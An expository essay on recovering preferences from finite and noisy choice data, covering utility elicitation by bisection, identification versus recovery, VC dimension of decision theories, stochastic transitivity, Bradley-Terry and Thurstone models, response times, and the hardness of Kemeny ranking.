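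Each answer halves the range. After ten, the elicitor knows that the pear's utility is between 819/1024 and 820/1024, or roughly 0.7998 and 0.8008. Thirty answers would narrow the range to less than a billionth.

With twenty fruits, once the elicitor knows the best and the worst, they need 180 answers to estimate the utilities of the other eighteen at this precision. If the elicitor takes the middle of each range, the estimates predict the choice between any two lotteries over these fruits whose expected utilities differ by more than 1/1024. So a finite number of answers can determine nearly all of an infinite table of choices. The questions also needn't cover every kind of lottery. Chambers and colleagues point out that if a chooser satisfies expected utility, preferences within a small region of lotteries determine the rest, provided the probability of every prize can vary a little within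 the region.

As with ranking, skipping questions can leave inconsistent choices undetected. Once the chooser has turned down an even chance of an apple, the elicitor never asks about smaller chances, so it won't find out if the chooser would have taken the lottery at 0.4. Refusing the lottery at 0.5 but taking it at 0.4 makes no sense for someone who prefers apples to plums.

### When more answers don't improve the estimate

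Halving works because expected utility reduces the whole table to a few numbers. An elicitor might instead assume only that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. In the earlier example from Chambers and colleagues, the chooser prefers larger numbers and the elicitor asks only about fractions strictly between 0 and 1. Under these assumptions, the answers for all such pairs leave "more is better" as the only possible preference on the whole range.

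If the elicitor stops after finitely many answers, the smallest fraction so far might be 1/100. A utility function could then equal x whenever x is at least 1/100, but climb steeply from 1/100 to 2 as x falls from 1/100 to 0. This function has no jumps and fits every answer, yet it puts 0 above everything else, including 1. If the elicitor then asks about 1/1000, moving the steep part closer to 0 makes the function fit again. This is possible after any finite number of questions, because there is always a smallest fraction and the steep part can go below it. The infinite table has no smallest fraction, so it rules out all such functions.

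The elicitor could fix this particular mistake by asking about 0 and 1 directly, but *Supplement to "Recovering Preferences from Finite Data"* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2021) shows that the same problem can occur across the whole range. Suppose the elicitor has asked about 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. An estimate that gives them utilities of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 fits the answers. Between each pair of neighbours, the estimate can also rise to +1 and fall to −1, for example with peaks at 0.3 and 0.6 and troughs at 0.4 and 0.7. It then wrongly ranks 0.3 above 0.8, and the answers can't reveal the error because the elicitor never asked about 0.3.

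With more questions, the peaks and troughs get closer together, until every option has both nearby. Two preferences are close if, whenever either one ranks x at least as high as y, the other ranks some option very near x at least as high as some option very near y. By this measure, the zigzag estimates approach total indifference whatever the chooser really prefers, even though each estimate fits every answer given so far.

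This is the gap between identification and recovery: the complete data identify the preference, but estimates from growing finite data need not approach it.

A straight line and a zigzag both fit the three points. Anyone would draw the straight line, and for this chooser it would be right. But the answers and continuity are also consistent with the zigzag, so an elicitor who picks the line is relying on a further assumption about what preferences are like. It is useful to know which assumptions of this kind are enough to justify that choice.

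### Conditions that close the gap

*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, by Chambers and colleagues, gives conditions under which any estimate that fits the answers approaches the true preference. There are three, plus a technical condition on the set of options that holds both for quantities of goods and for lotteries over a finite set of prizes.

One is that the preference is locally strict, meaning that whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options as close as we like to x and y for which the ranking is strict. Someone who is indifferent between all room temperatures from 19 to 21 degrees has a preference that isn't locally strict. If that person always happens to pick the warmer of two such rooms, their choices in this range will match those of someone who prefers more warmth. If we allow regions of indifference, a pick again shows only that one option is at least as good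 as another.

The experiments must also be exhaustive, meaning that the options used come arbitrarily close to every option in the set, and that the agent eventually chooses between every pair of those options. The full sequence contains infinitely many questions, but the agent faces only finitely many by any given time.

These two conditions are enough for identification. Suppose two choosers, Ann and Ben, have different continuous and locally strict preferences. Then, swapping their names if necessary, there are options x and y such that Ann finds x at least as good as y, while Ben strictly prefers y to x. Because Ben's preference is continuous, he also strictly prefers y′ to x′ for all x′ and y′ close enough to x and y. Because Ann's preference is locally strict, she strictly prefers x′ to y′ for some of these nearby pairs, and by continuity she does so for every pair in some small region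 of them. An exhaustive sequence eventually includes a question from that region, and Ann and Ben answer it differently.

The remaining condition for recovery is that the class of preferences the elicitor considers must be closed, meaning that if a sequence of preferences in the class approaches a limit, the limit belongs to the class too. The zigzags break this condition because each is locally strict but their limit, total indifference, isn't. A simpler example is a sequence of V-shaped utility functions on the numbers from 0 to 1. The kth function falls from 1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 1/k, then rises back to 1 at x = 1. As k grows, the preferences approach a relation in which 0 is tied with every other number and larger numbers are better among the rest. This limit isn't locally strict, because 0 is tied with 1 but no option near 0 is strictly better than any option near 1. It isn't transitive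 either, although every preference in the sequence is.

Theorem 1 of the paper shows that if the class is closed, all its preferences are locally strict, and the experiments are exhaustive, then estimates from the class that fit all the answers so far will approach the same preference in the class, whichever estimates the elicitor picks. If the chooser's true preference is in the class, the estimates will approach that preference.

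The elicitor might have chosen the wrong class of preferences. For preferences that always favour more over less, Chambers and colleagues show in *Preference Identification* that either no preference in the class fits the answers after some finite number of them, or the set of those that fit shrinks towards a single preference. So the elicitor doesn't need to know at the start that a suitable preference exists.

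Assuming that more is better is also the most practical way to meet the conditions. Suppose the options are baskets of apples and pears, in any quantities, and the chooser prefers a basket with more of both. The elicitor wants to know whether the chooser prefers 4 kg of apples with 1 kg of pears to 2 kg of each, but has only seen them choose 3.9 kg of apples with 0.9 kg of pears over 2.1 kg of each. The chooser must prefer the basket with 4 kg of apples, because it has more of both fruits than the basket they chose, while 2 kg of each is less of both than the basket they rejected. Whenever the chooser strictly prefers one basket to another, continuity ensures that the elicitor can find a question like this about slightly different baskets. A zigzag is impossible because it would rank some smaller baskets above larger ones.

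Requiring full transitivity as well can invalidate the guarantee, because the class of transitive preferences that favour more over less isn't closed in general. Chambers and colleagues use a weaker condition: if x is at least as good as y, y is strictly better than z, and z is at least as good as w, then x must be at least as good as w. Some estimates may then violate transitivity, but the violations disappear in the limit if the chooser's preferences are transitive.

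Some settings have no agreed direction of improvement. *Preference Identification* gives the example of school choice, where the assumption would require every family to rank the schools in the same order. The elicitor then has to restrict the class of preferences in some other way, for example by assuming expected utility for lotteries over schools.

### From the preference relation to a utility function

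An elicitor who recovers the preference relation may still fail to recover a utility function. *Recovering Utility*, by Chambers and colleagues, shows that this can happen even if the estimated preference is exactly right from the start. Suppose the four fruits have utilities 1, 0.8, 0.3 and 0. Dividing all four by a thousand and adding 1 gives 1.001, 1.0008, 1.0003 and 1, which represent the same choices between lotteries. If the elicitor divides by ever larger numbers as the data grow, the four utilities approach 1, and in the limit the chooser appears indifferent between all the fruits.

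Fixing the scale can solve this problem, but not every way of doing so works. If the squares of the four utilities must add up to 1, all four can still approach 1/2. Fixing the utilities of the best and worst fruits at 1 and 0 works, but the elicitor has to know which fruits these are, and they may differ between people.

Money avoids this difficulty, since we can usually assume that everyone prefers more of it. If the prizes range from £0 to £100, the elicitor can set the utility of £0 at 0 and of £100 at 1 for every chooser. Chambers and colleagues prove that, on this scale, the estimated utilities approach the true ones whenever the estimated preferences approach the true preferences. The result covers acts that pay a money lottery in each state of the world. If the chooser satisfies subjective expected utility, it recovers their beliefs as well as their utilities. They also show that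 a suitable sequence of finite experiments recovers the preferences themselves, at least if the elicitor can treat each pick as a strict preference when there is no tie. To read the estimates as the chooser's actual beliefs, the elicitor must still assume that money matters equally to the chooser in every state.

Another approach is to value each lottery by its certainty equivalent, the sure amount the chooser finds equally good. As the estimated preferences approach the true ones, so do these values. The elicitor can find each value by repeatedly halving the range of amounts it could lie in. For an even chance of £100 or nothing, ten choices between the lottery and a sure amount locate the certainty equivalent to within 10p.

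Without such a fixed scale, the results are weaker. Some sequence of utility functions that fit the data will approach the true one, but the elicitor may not know how to pick it. This matters most to economists who want a utility function of a particular form because its parameters measure traits such as patience or risk aversion.

### How much data a theory needs

Theorem 1 guarantees that the estimates will eventually become accurate, but it gives no limit on how many questions this will take. How quickly an elicitor can learn depends on how flexible the theory of the chooser is. A standard measure of this flexibility in machine learning is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the length of the longest questionnaire for which the theory can fit every possible set of answers.

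The theory that a chooser has a strict ranking of twenty options has a VC dimension of 19. A questionnaire with 19 pairs can link the options in a chain, the first against the second, the second against the third, and so on, and any set of answers will fit some ranking. But any twenty different pairs must include a closed loop, such as apple–pear, pear–plum and plum–apple, and the answers could form a cycle around it, which no ranking fits. The insertion method can ask up to 69 questions without risking a cycle only because each question depends on the earlier answers. If the supply of options is unlimited, the VC dimension is infinite, because a questionnaire of any length can use pairs that have no options in common. Redescribing each fruit by what the chooser turned down made transitivity untestable for the same reason.

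In *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, Basu and Echenique (2020) apply VC dimension to theories of choice under uncertainty. They imagine a theorist who submits favourable experimental results to a journal editor. The editor worries that the theorist designed a questionnaire on which the theory couldn't fail, but can rule this out if the questionnaire has more questions than the theory's VC dimension.

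Their options are bets that pay a stated amount of utility in each state of the world, so only the chooser's beliefs are unknown. They compare three theories. Under expected utility, the chooser has one probability for each state. The other two theories allow for a pattern that Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961. Many people would rather bet on an urn they know is half red and half black than on an urn with an unknown mix of the two colours, whether they are betting on red or on black. No single probability for each colour explains this, because red and black in the unknown urn would both need probabilities below 1/2, and the two must add up to 1.

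In max–min expected utility, the chooser has a set of probability distributions and values each bet by the least favourable one. Someone who thinks the share of red could be anywhere between 30% and 70% would treat both bets on the unknown urn as 30% chances. In Choquet expected utility, the chooser gives each event a weight, but the weights don't have to add up as probabilities do.

Basu and Echenique find that theories differ greatly in the number of questions needed to guarantee that some possible answers would contradict them. The VC dimension of expected utility grows linearly with the number of states, and with ten states eleven questions are enough. Choquet expected utility requires more than 250 questions with ten states and more than 180,000 with twenty. Max–min expected utility has an infinite VC dimension with three or more states, so no number of questions is enough.

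A theory's VC dimension also determines how many questions an elicitor needs to ask. Suppose the elicitor asks questions drawn at random from an unknown source and wants to predict the chooser's answers to further questions from that source. A theory is learnable if, for any error rate ε and any risk δ of exceeding it, some number of questions is enough for every preference in the theory and every such source. By a general theorem from machine learning, a theory is learnable if and only if its VC dimension V is finite. The number of questions needed is roughly proportional to (V + ln(1/δ))/ε. For a 5% error rate and a 1% risk of exceeding it, this formula gives about 290 questions for expected utility with ten states. For Choquet expected utility, it gives at least 5,100 with ten states and 3.7 million with twenty. The true numbers could differ by a constant factor, but the comparison between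 theories would remain.

Restricting a theory reduces how much must be asked. For example, max–min expected utility becomes learnable if the set of probability distributions has a limited number of corners. For choices over time, *Learning Time Dependent Choice* (2018) finds that the VC dimension of the most general discounting theory differs from the number of dates by at most one, while for more structured versions it grows only with the logarithm of the number of dates. The number of parameters in a theory isn't a reliable guide to its VC dimension, however, because some theories with a single parameter have an infinite VC dimension.

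The result for max–min expected utility is compatible with *Preference Identification*, where Chambers and colleagues conclude that growing data will recover a max–min chooser's preference. Recovery concerns one chooser and one exhaustive sequence of questions, and the time it takes can depend on both, whereas learnability requires a number of questions, fixed in advance, that is enough for every chooser the theory allows. An elicitor studying a max–min chooser can therefore expect the estimates to approach the truth eventually, but has no general way to tell when to stop.

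## Theory of noisy choices: what choice probabilities can and cannot show

So far we have assumed that a chooser who takes an apple over a pear once will always do so. But people often change their answer when they face the same pair again, so a single pick may reflect a slip, a passing mood or a near tie. We can therefore replace each entry in the choice table with a choice probability, the long-run share of occasions on which the chooser takes the first option over the second. For twenty options, the complete table then has 190 numbers between 0 and 1 instead of 190 picks.

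### Two models of noise

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 that each option has a fixed strength, which the chooser perceives with an error that changes from one occasion to the next. The chooser takes whichever option seems stronger at the time. If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the probability of taking x over y is

p(x, y) = Φ(u(x) − u(y)),

where u(x) and u(y) are the true strengths and Φ(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below d. The unit of strength is the standard deviation of the difference between two errors.

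*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) fits this model to the answers of 303 students in Vienna, who compared six European universities in pairs as places to spend a semester. With Stockholm's strength set to 0, the estimates are 0.982 for London and 0.561 for Paris, so the model predicts that London beats Paris with probability Φ(0.421) = 0.66. Between those two, 186 students chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. Splitting the last group evenly gives London 66%.

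The other standard model gives each option a positive strength π and sets

p(x, y) = π(x) / (π(x) + π(y)).

Ernst Zermelo devised the Bradley-Terry model for chess in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023). Suppose an apple has strength 6, a pear 3 and a plum 1. The chooser takes the apple over the pear with probability 6/(6+3), or 0.67, the pear over the plum with probability 3/(3+1), or 0.75, and the apple over the plum with probability 6/(6+1), or 0.86. The odds of taking the apple over the plum, 6 to 1, are the product of the odds for the apple over the pear, 2 to 1, and the pear over the plum, 3 to 1.

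Thurstone's model, fitted to the first two of these probabilities, predicts 0.87 for the third. An elicitor would need several thousand repetitions to tell the two predictions apart, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the fitted models are usually very similar in practice. The Bradley–Terry formula also follows from Thurstone's process if the errors have a Gumbel distribution, which is slightly lopsided. Averaging many small impressions of an option tends to produce normal errors, while going by the strongest of many impressions often produces Gumbel errors.

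In both models, twenty strengths determine all 190 probabilities. The probabilities depend only on how the strengths compare with each other, so, as Cattelan points out, an elicitor can't combine two studies that have no option in common.

Noise can also produce cycles. If the elicitor asks the chooser with strengths 6, 3 and 1 about each pair once, the three answers form a cycle with probability 1/7, even though the strengths are ordered. One cycle in a table of single answers is therefore weak evidence against transitivity. The elicitor needs a version of transitivity that applies to the probabilities.

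### Three versions of transitivity

There are three common versions. Suppose the chooser takes x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time.

- **Weak stochastic transitivity:** p(x, z) is at least 1/2.
- **Moderate stochastic transitivity:** p(x, z) is greater than the smaller of p(x, y) and p(y, z), or all three are equal.
- **Strong stochastic transitivity:** p(x, z) is at least as great as the larger of p(x, y) and p(y, z), and strictly greater if both are above 1/2.

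If p(x, y) is 0.7 and p(y, z) is 0.8, the weak version requires p(x, z) to be at least 0.5, the moderate version requires more than 0.7, and the strong version more than 0.8.

Si (2026) explains in *Is Complexity the Problem?* that each version corresponds to a view about where the noise comes from. Strong stochastic transitivity holds if the choice probability depends only on the utilities of the two options, rising with the first and falling with the second. The weaker versions allow some pairs to be harder to compare than others. Two laptops that differ only in colour are easy to compare, but if they differ in operating system, speed and price, the comparison is hard, and someone may waver even if one is much better. In the moderate version, the choice probability depends on the utility gap divided by the difficulty of the comparison. Difficulty has to behave like a distance, so the difficulty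 of comparing x and z can't exceed the difficulty of comparing x and y plus that of comparing y and z. The weak version drops this restriction.

Strong stochastic transitivity follows if the errors are independent and identically distributed, meaning each option's error is a separate draw from the same distribution. The difference between two errors then has the same distribution for every pair, so a wider utility gap makes the choice more reliable. If x is better than y and y is better than z, the gap is widest between x and z, so the choice between them is the most reliable.

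It doesn't follow from every random utility model, because such a model requires only that the chooser take whichever option has the higher utility at that moment. Suppose each fruit's utility is the roll of its own three-sided die. The apple's die shows 2, 4 or 9, the pear's shows 1, 6 or 8, and the plum's shows 3, 5 or 7. All three average 5. But the apple beats the pear in five of the nine possible combinations, and the pear beats the plum and the plum beats the apple equally often. The rolls are independent, but their distributions differ.

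Errors with identical distributions can also produce a cycle if they aren't independent. A person with three equally common moods might rank the fruits apple, pear, plum in one mood, pear, plum, apple in another, and plum, apple, pear in the third. Each fruit comes first, second and third equally often. Yet the person chooses the apple over the pear, the pear over the plum, and the plum over the apple in two moods out of three each.

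Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, conclude that fitting a random utility model does not prove that an agent is rational. For example, a politician who argues as a republican or a socialist depending on a coin toss would fit one. In the data they re-analysed, 4 of the 26 people made choices that fit a random utility model but violated weak stochastic transitivity.

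### What repetition costs

To learn which of two options the chooser takes more often, the elicitor can ask about the pair n times and go with the majority. Hoeffding's bound, a standard inequality for averages of independent observations, limits the risk of naming the wrong option. If the chooser takes the more-chosen option with probability p, the risk is at most

e^(−2n(p − 1/2)²).

For 95% confidence the risk must be no more than 1/20, so it is enough for n to be at least ln 20 / (2(p − 1/2)²). This gives 24 repetitions if p is 0.75, 600 if p is 0.55, and about 15,000 if p is 0.51. Halving the distance between p and 1/2 quadruples the number. The bound is cautious. An exact calculation gives 9 repetitions for 0.75 and about 270 for 0.55, and these numbers grow in the same way as p approaches 1/2.

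A whole table needs more repetitions of each pair, because 95% confidence in each of 190 entries still allows nine or ten of them to be wrong. For 95% confidence that all 190 are right, the same bound requires 66 repetitions of each pair if every p is 0.75. At ten seconds a question, this takes about 35 hours, compared with half an hour for a chooser who makes no errors. If every p is 0.55, it takes 36 days.

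These figures assume that the answers are independent. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it to be consistent provides little new information after the first question. The elicitor also doesn't know p in advance, and if the chooser is exactly evenly split, no number of repetitions will produce a reliable majority.

The pairs that take the most repeated choices to rank are those where the chooser is split almost evenly, say 55 to 45. If the errors are independent and identically distributed, the chooser must find such options nearly equal, so these pairs don't matter much. But if some pairs are hard to compare, a 55 to 45 split can occur despite a large difference in utility.

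### The preference with the fewest contradictions

An elicitor doesn't always have to repeat questions, because errors can also average out across different questions if the answers all come from one underlying preference. Chambers and colleagues use this idea in a model where Alice draws pairs of options at random and Bob sometimes makes mistakes in choosing between them. Alice doesn't need to know Bob's chance of choosing the option he prefers, which can vary from pair to pair as long as it stays above 1/2.

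With errors in the data, there may be no preference that fits every answer. Chambers and colleagues therefore choose the preference that contradicts the fewest answers, which they call the Kemeny-minimising estimator. Suppose that Bob has faced each pair of three fruits ten times. He took the apple over the pear seven times, the pear over the plum eight times, and the plum over the apple six times, so the majorities form a cycle. The ranking apple, pear, plum contradicts 3 + 2 + 6 = 11 of the 30 answers, and every other ranking contradicts at least 13. The estimator breaks the cycle by overruling the narrowest majority. (With many options, finding the best ranking can be a hard computing problem.)

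The estimator works because the true preference contradicts slightly fewer answers, on average, than any rival. Suppose Bob errs on 40% of questions, and a rival preference reverses his true ranking for one pair in ten. On average, the true preference contradicts 40% of Bob's answers. The rival contradicts 60% of his answers about the disputed pairs and 40% of the others, or 42% overall. After 100 questions, the true preference is ahead by an average of two answers, and chance can easily eliminate that lead. After 10,000 questions, it is ahead by about 200, while chance typically moves the lead by about 30.

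Theorem 2 of the paper guarantees that the probability that the estimate is within any given distance of Bob's true preference approaches 1 as the number of questions grows. As in the error-free case, the class of preferences must be closed and all its members locally strict. The random questions must also be able to come from any part of the set of options and must almost never involve a tie. Closedness matters even more here than without errors, because a class that allows zigzags would let the estimator treat every error as part of Bob's preference.

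Theorem 3 says how fast this happens. Let r(η) be the smallest average lead per question that a true preference can have over a rival at least η away from it. In the example above, the lead was 0.02. If the class has a finite VC dimension, the number of questions that guarantees an estimate within η of the truth, with probability at least 1 − δ, is at most of the order of

(1/r(η)²) × ln(1/δ).

As with Hoeffding's bound, halving the lead quadruples the number of questions needed. The guarantee covers every preference in the class. If the VC dimension is infinite, the estimates still approach the truth, but the theorem gives no rate of convergence.

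The guarantee can be very weak. For expected utility with d prizes, suppose Bob's chance of picking the better lottery exceeds 1/2 by an amount proportional to the utility gap. Chambers and colleagues show that the required number of questions then grows no faster than (1/η)^(8(d − 1) + 4). With four fruits the exponent is 28, so halving η multiplies this bound by about 270 million, though the number of questions actually needed may be far smaller. An elicitor who correctly assumes Bradley–Terry errors can usually halve the margin of error with four times as much data. If that assumption is wrong, the estimates may converge to the wrong preference, whereas the Kemeny estimator only requires Bob to be right more often than not on every pair.

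### Cycles that nobody has

Suppose now that the elicitor has somehow learned every choice probability exactly. Several things about the chooser's preferences still remain open.

Many tables of choice probabilities combine answers from different people. London's 66% against Paris could mean that every student wavers, or that two-thirds of them always choose London. A population can also have a cycle that none of its members has. If three equal groups rank options A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, then two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The combined table shows a cycle in which each option beats the next with probability 2/3, although everyone's preferences are transitive and nobody makes mistakes. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox for voters in 1785. The numbers are the same as for the person with three moods, so we can't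 tell from the table whether it describes a divided population or a changeable individual.

Milder violations are ambiguous in the same way. Si discusses an experiment with snacks in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks only 61% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require the last figure to be above 84%. Perhaps chocolate and fruit are hard to compare. But the same three figures arise if nobody ever wavers and the population consists of:

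| Share of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks |
| 23% | Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's |

But differences between people can't explain every pattern. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C only 60% of the time. If nobody wavers, 10% of people prefer B to A and 10% prefer C to B. Anyone who prefers C to A must be in at least one of these groups, so at most 20% can prefer C to A, but the data show 40%. Si proves that the pattern is still impossible even if people waver, as long as each person satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. A single person who finds A and C especially hard to compare could produce this pattern.

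Combined data can therefore rule out some explanations. In the snack experiment and another on judging image similarity, Si finds that differences between people explain the violations better than difficult comparisons do.

### Cyclic preferences with a transitive double

Transitive preferences can produce a cycle in choice probabilities, so such a cycle doesn't prove that the preferences are cyclic. Fosgerau and Rehbeck (2023) show in *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* that, for a large class of nontransitive preferences, nothing else in the choice probabilities distinguishes them from transitive ones either.

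They consider one fixed menu and suppose that each option has a value v of its own, which can change with its price or quality. In the nontransitive model, how strongly the chooser is drawn to an option depends on the values of everything on the menu, and the chooser takes each option with a probability proportional to this strength. In the transitive model, each option contributes only its own value, but the chooser cares about how to randomise. For a pair, the chooser picks the probability p of taking x that maximises

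p × v(x) + (1 − p) × v(y) − C(p),

where C is a convex cost function that makes some probabilities costlier than others.

The two models produce the same choice probabilities if the strengths vary continuously with the values and satisfy a condition called cyclic monotonicity. The condition implies that raising one option's value, with the others fixed, never makes the chooser less likely to take it. The proof uses the fact that probabilities satisfying cyclic monotonicity are the slopes of a convex function of the values. A standard transformation of that function gives the cost function.

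For example, suppose an apple's strength is 2e^v(apple) when the alternative is a pear, whose strength is e^v(pear). If their values are equal, the chooser takes the apple two-thirds of the time. If the pear has the same advantage over the plum, and the plum over the apple, the probabilities form a cycle. But consider someone for whom the three fruits have equal values and whose cost function for the first pair is

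C(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) − p ln 2.

This cost is lowest when p is 2/3, so this person also takes the apple two-thirds of the time. If the value of either fruit changes, both choosers' probabilities change by the same amount.

The result applies to one menu at a time, so the transitive model has a lot of freedom. To fit this example, its cost function has to favour the apple over the pear, the pear over the plum, and the plum over the apple. If the elicitor assumes one symmetric cost function for every pair, strong stochastic transitivity must hold and the cycle refutes the transitive model. But the elicitor can't tell from the choice probabilities alone whether the preferences are cyclic or the costs differ between pairs. Fosgerau and Rehbeck suggest looking at other evidence, such as decision times or brain scans.

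### Utility differences hidden by noise

A 90% majority suggests a stronger preference than a 75% majority, but how much stronger depends on the noise. Suppose someone takes an apple over a plum 90% of the time and a pear over a plum 75% of the time. With Bradley–Terry errors, the apple's lead over the plum is twice the pear's. With normal errors it is 1.9 times the pear's, and with exponential errors 2.3 times.

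These calculations all assume that the noise is the same for every pair. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) point out in *Time Will Tell* that without any assumption about the noise, choice probabilities don't even reveal which option has the higher utility. They define an option's utility as its average over the chooser's fluctuations. An option that is usually slightly ahead but occasionally far behind will win most choices but can still have the lower average.

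They illustrate this with a choice between £1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of £20. The chooser's utility for £m is m^α, where α reflects their attitude to risk on that occasion and is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.4. The lottery has the higher expected utility whenever α is above 1, so the chooser takes it 40% of the time. But its expected utility can be up to 2.31 above that of the sure £1 and at most 0.83 below it, and is about 0.05 higher on average. An elicitor who assumed symmetric noise would wrongly conclude that the sure £1 has the higher utility on average.

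This example depends on how we compare utilities between occasions. The unit of an expected utility scale is arbitrary, and the calculation gives £1 a utility of 1 whatever the chooser's mood. If we instead give £20 a utility of 1 on every occasion, the sure £1 has the higher average utility by about 0.05, and no choice between the two options changes. So the elicitor needs some way to compare the strength of the chooser's preferences on different occasions before asking which option has the higher average utility.

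### What response times add

The speed of a choice may provide this comparison. People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. Psychologists have found this pattern in tasks ranging from saying which of two numbers is larger to picking a favourite colour. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that the chooser decides faster when the utility difference on that occasion is larger, whichever option it favours. The elicitor doesn't need to know exactly how speed depends on the difference.

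Suppose the chooser takes an apple over a pear with probability p. Let F(apple)(t) be the proportion of apple choices that take no longer than time t, and define F(pear)(t) in the same way. Their main theorem says that if

F(pear)(t) ≤ (p / (1 − p)) × F(apple)(t) for every t,

then the apple's utility is at least as high as the pear's in every model of this kind that fits the data, whatever the shape of the noise. If the inequality is strict for some t, the apple's utility is strictly higher.

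The condition means that, for any time limit, the chooser picks the apple within the limit at least as often as the pear. Suppose the chooser takes the apple in 60% of a long series of repetitions. If 12% of all repetitions end in an apple choice within a second and 6% in a pear choice within a second, and the apple also leads for every other time limit, the apple has the higher utility. If the one-second figures are 5% for the apple and 15% for the pear, the condition fails, and the 60% majority is not enough to conclude which fruit has the higher utility.

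To see why this works, suppose a choice takes time t when the utility difference is d. Apple choices faster than t come from occasions when the apple was ahead by more than d, and pear choices faster than t from occasions when the pear was ahead by more than d. The condition therefore means that, for every d, the apple is ahead by more than d at least as often as the pear is, so the average difference can't favour the pear.

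In the lottery example, the very fastest choices are all for the lottery, because the sure £1 is never ahead by more than 0.83. The elicitor therefore can't use the theorem to conclude that the sure £1 has the higher utility. The elicitor also can't conclude that the lottery does, because the chooser takes the sure £1 more often overall. Assuming symmetric noise would have given the elicitor the wrong answer.

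Response times can also help to explain a cycle. Suppose the person with three moods gives their first, second and third fruits utilities of 3, 2 and 1. The apple's utility is 1 higher than the pear's in two moods and 2 lower in the third, so the average difference is zero. The pear is chosen less often but faster, so the condition fails, as it does for the other two pairs. But if all three pairs in a cycle met the condition strictly, no utility function could fit the data with any kind of noise. That would be much better evidence of cyclic preferences than the choice probabilities alone.

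If the elicitor assumes symmetric noise, response times can reveal preferences for pairs that the chooser has never faced. For each pair, the elicitor finds the time by which a fraction (1 − p)/p of the choices of the more popular option have occurred, where p is the share of all choices that went to that option. If the chooser takes the apple over the pear 80% of the time, this is the time by which a quarter of the apple choices have occurred. If they take the apple over the plum 90% of the time, it is the time by which a ninth have occurred. Suppose the first time is two seconds and the second is one. The chooser's preference for the apple over the pear must then be weaker than their preference for the apple over the plum, so they prefer the pear to the plum. If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues can calculate the exact probability of choosing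 the pear over the plum.

An elicitor who believes in Thurstone's or Bradley and Terry's model loses nothing by using the main theorem, because the condition recovers every preference correctly when the data come from a model with symmetric noise and response times that depend on utility differences in this way. But the elicitor needs the whole distribution of response times for each pair, which takes many repetitions. The method also assumes that quick choices result from large utility differences. Someone who grabs the apple out of habit will choose quickly even if they would enjoy the pear more, and the elicitor will mistake the habit for a strong preference.

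## The computing power that the idealisation assumes

Chambers and colleagues give conditions under which the preference that contradicts the fewest of a noisy chooser's answers approaches the chooser's true preference as the data grow. But the elicitor still has to find that preference, and trying every ranking soon becomes impractical as the number of options grows. The chooser may also lack the computing power to work out what an option is worth, which can be a hard problem.

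### A table with two best rankings

Add a kiwi to the four fruits, and suppose the chooser has made one choice from each of the ten pairs.

| Fruit | Chosen over | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| apple | pear, fig | 2 |
| pear | fig, plum, kiwi | 3 |
| fig | plum, kiwi | 2 |
| plum | apple, kiwi | 2 |
| kiwi | apple | 1 |

The chooser took the apple over the pear, the pear over the plum, and the plum over the apple. They also took the apple over the fig, the fig over the kiwi, and the kiwi over the apple. Any ranking must contradict at least one choice in each cycle, and the cycles share no choices, so every ranking contradicts at least two choices.

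The ranking apple, pear, fig, plum, kiwi contradicts two of the choices, because the chooser took the plum and the kiwi over the apple. The ranking pear, fig, plum, kiwi, apple also contradicts two, because the chooser took the apple over the pear and the fig. The other 118 rankings contradict at least three. The two best rankings therefore put the other four fruits in the same order, but one puts the apple first and the other puts it last.

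Mathematicians draw a table like this as a tournament, with a dot for each option and an arrow from the chosen option to the rejected one in every pair. A feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose reversal removes all the cycles. Finding the smallest such set is the same problem as finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices.

### How hard the search is

The elicitor can find a best ranking of twenty options without trying all 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings. If we remove the last option from a best ranking, what remains must be a best ranking of the other options. The elicitor can therefore rank small sets of options first and use those rankings to find the best rankings of larger sets. Twenty options have about a million subsets, which a computer can work through in seconds. But each extra option doubles the number of subsets, and sixty options have more than 10¹⁸.

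No known method avoids this kind of growth in every case. The problem is NP-hard, so a method whose running time grew only polynomially (like n² or n⁵) would also give polynomial methods for a huge class of other problems, including many that people have failed for decades to solve efficiently. In *Voting schemes for which it can be difficult to tell who won*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) gave the first proof that merging rankings with the fewest contradictions is NP-hard, according to Peters (2026) in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*. Their proof relies on ties between options, which can't occur in a table with one pick for every pair.

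*Ranking tournaments* (Alon, 2006) showed that finding the best ranking is hard even when the table is complete. Researchers already knew that the problem is hard if some pairs have no arrow. Alon started from an incomplete table and replaced each option with a large group of copies, which turned each arrow into a bundle of arrows. He then filled the pairs that still had no arrow with arrows that behave like coin tosses. Every ranking contradicts about half of these added arrows, so which ranking is best depends on the bundles. An efficient method for complete tables would therefore solve the incomplete ones too.

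A similar difficulty arises if a chooser ranks a long list of options on three occasions and the elicitor wants the single ranking that disagrees least with all three. Peters proved in July 2026 that finding this ranking is NP-hard, settling a question that had been open for 25 years. The AI model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found the central construction, and a computer has checked the proof. Madarasi (2026) independently proved the same result in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, and also showed that it is hard to tell which option comes first in a best ranking. Even checking whether a proposed ranking is a best one is hard, as *Kemeny Consensus Complexity* (2021) had shown for rankings in general.

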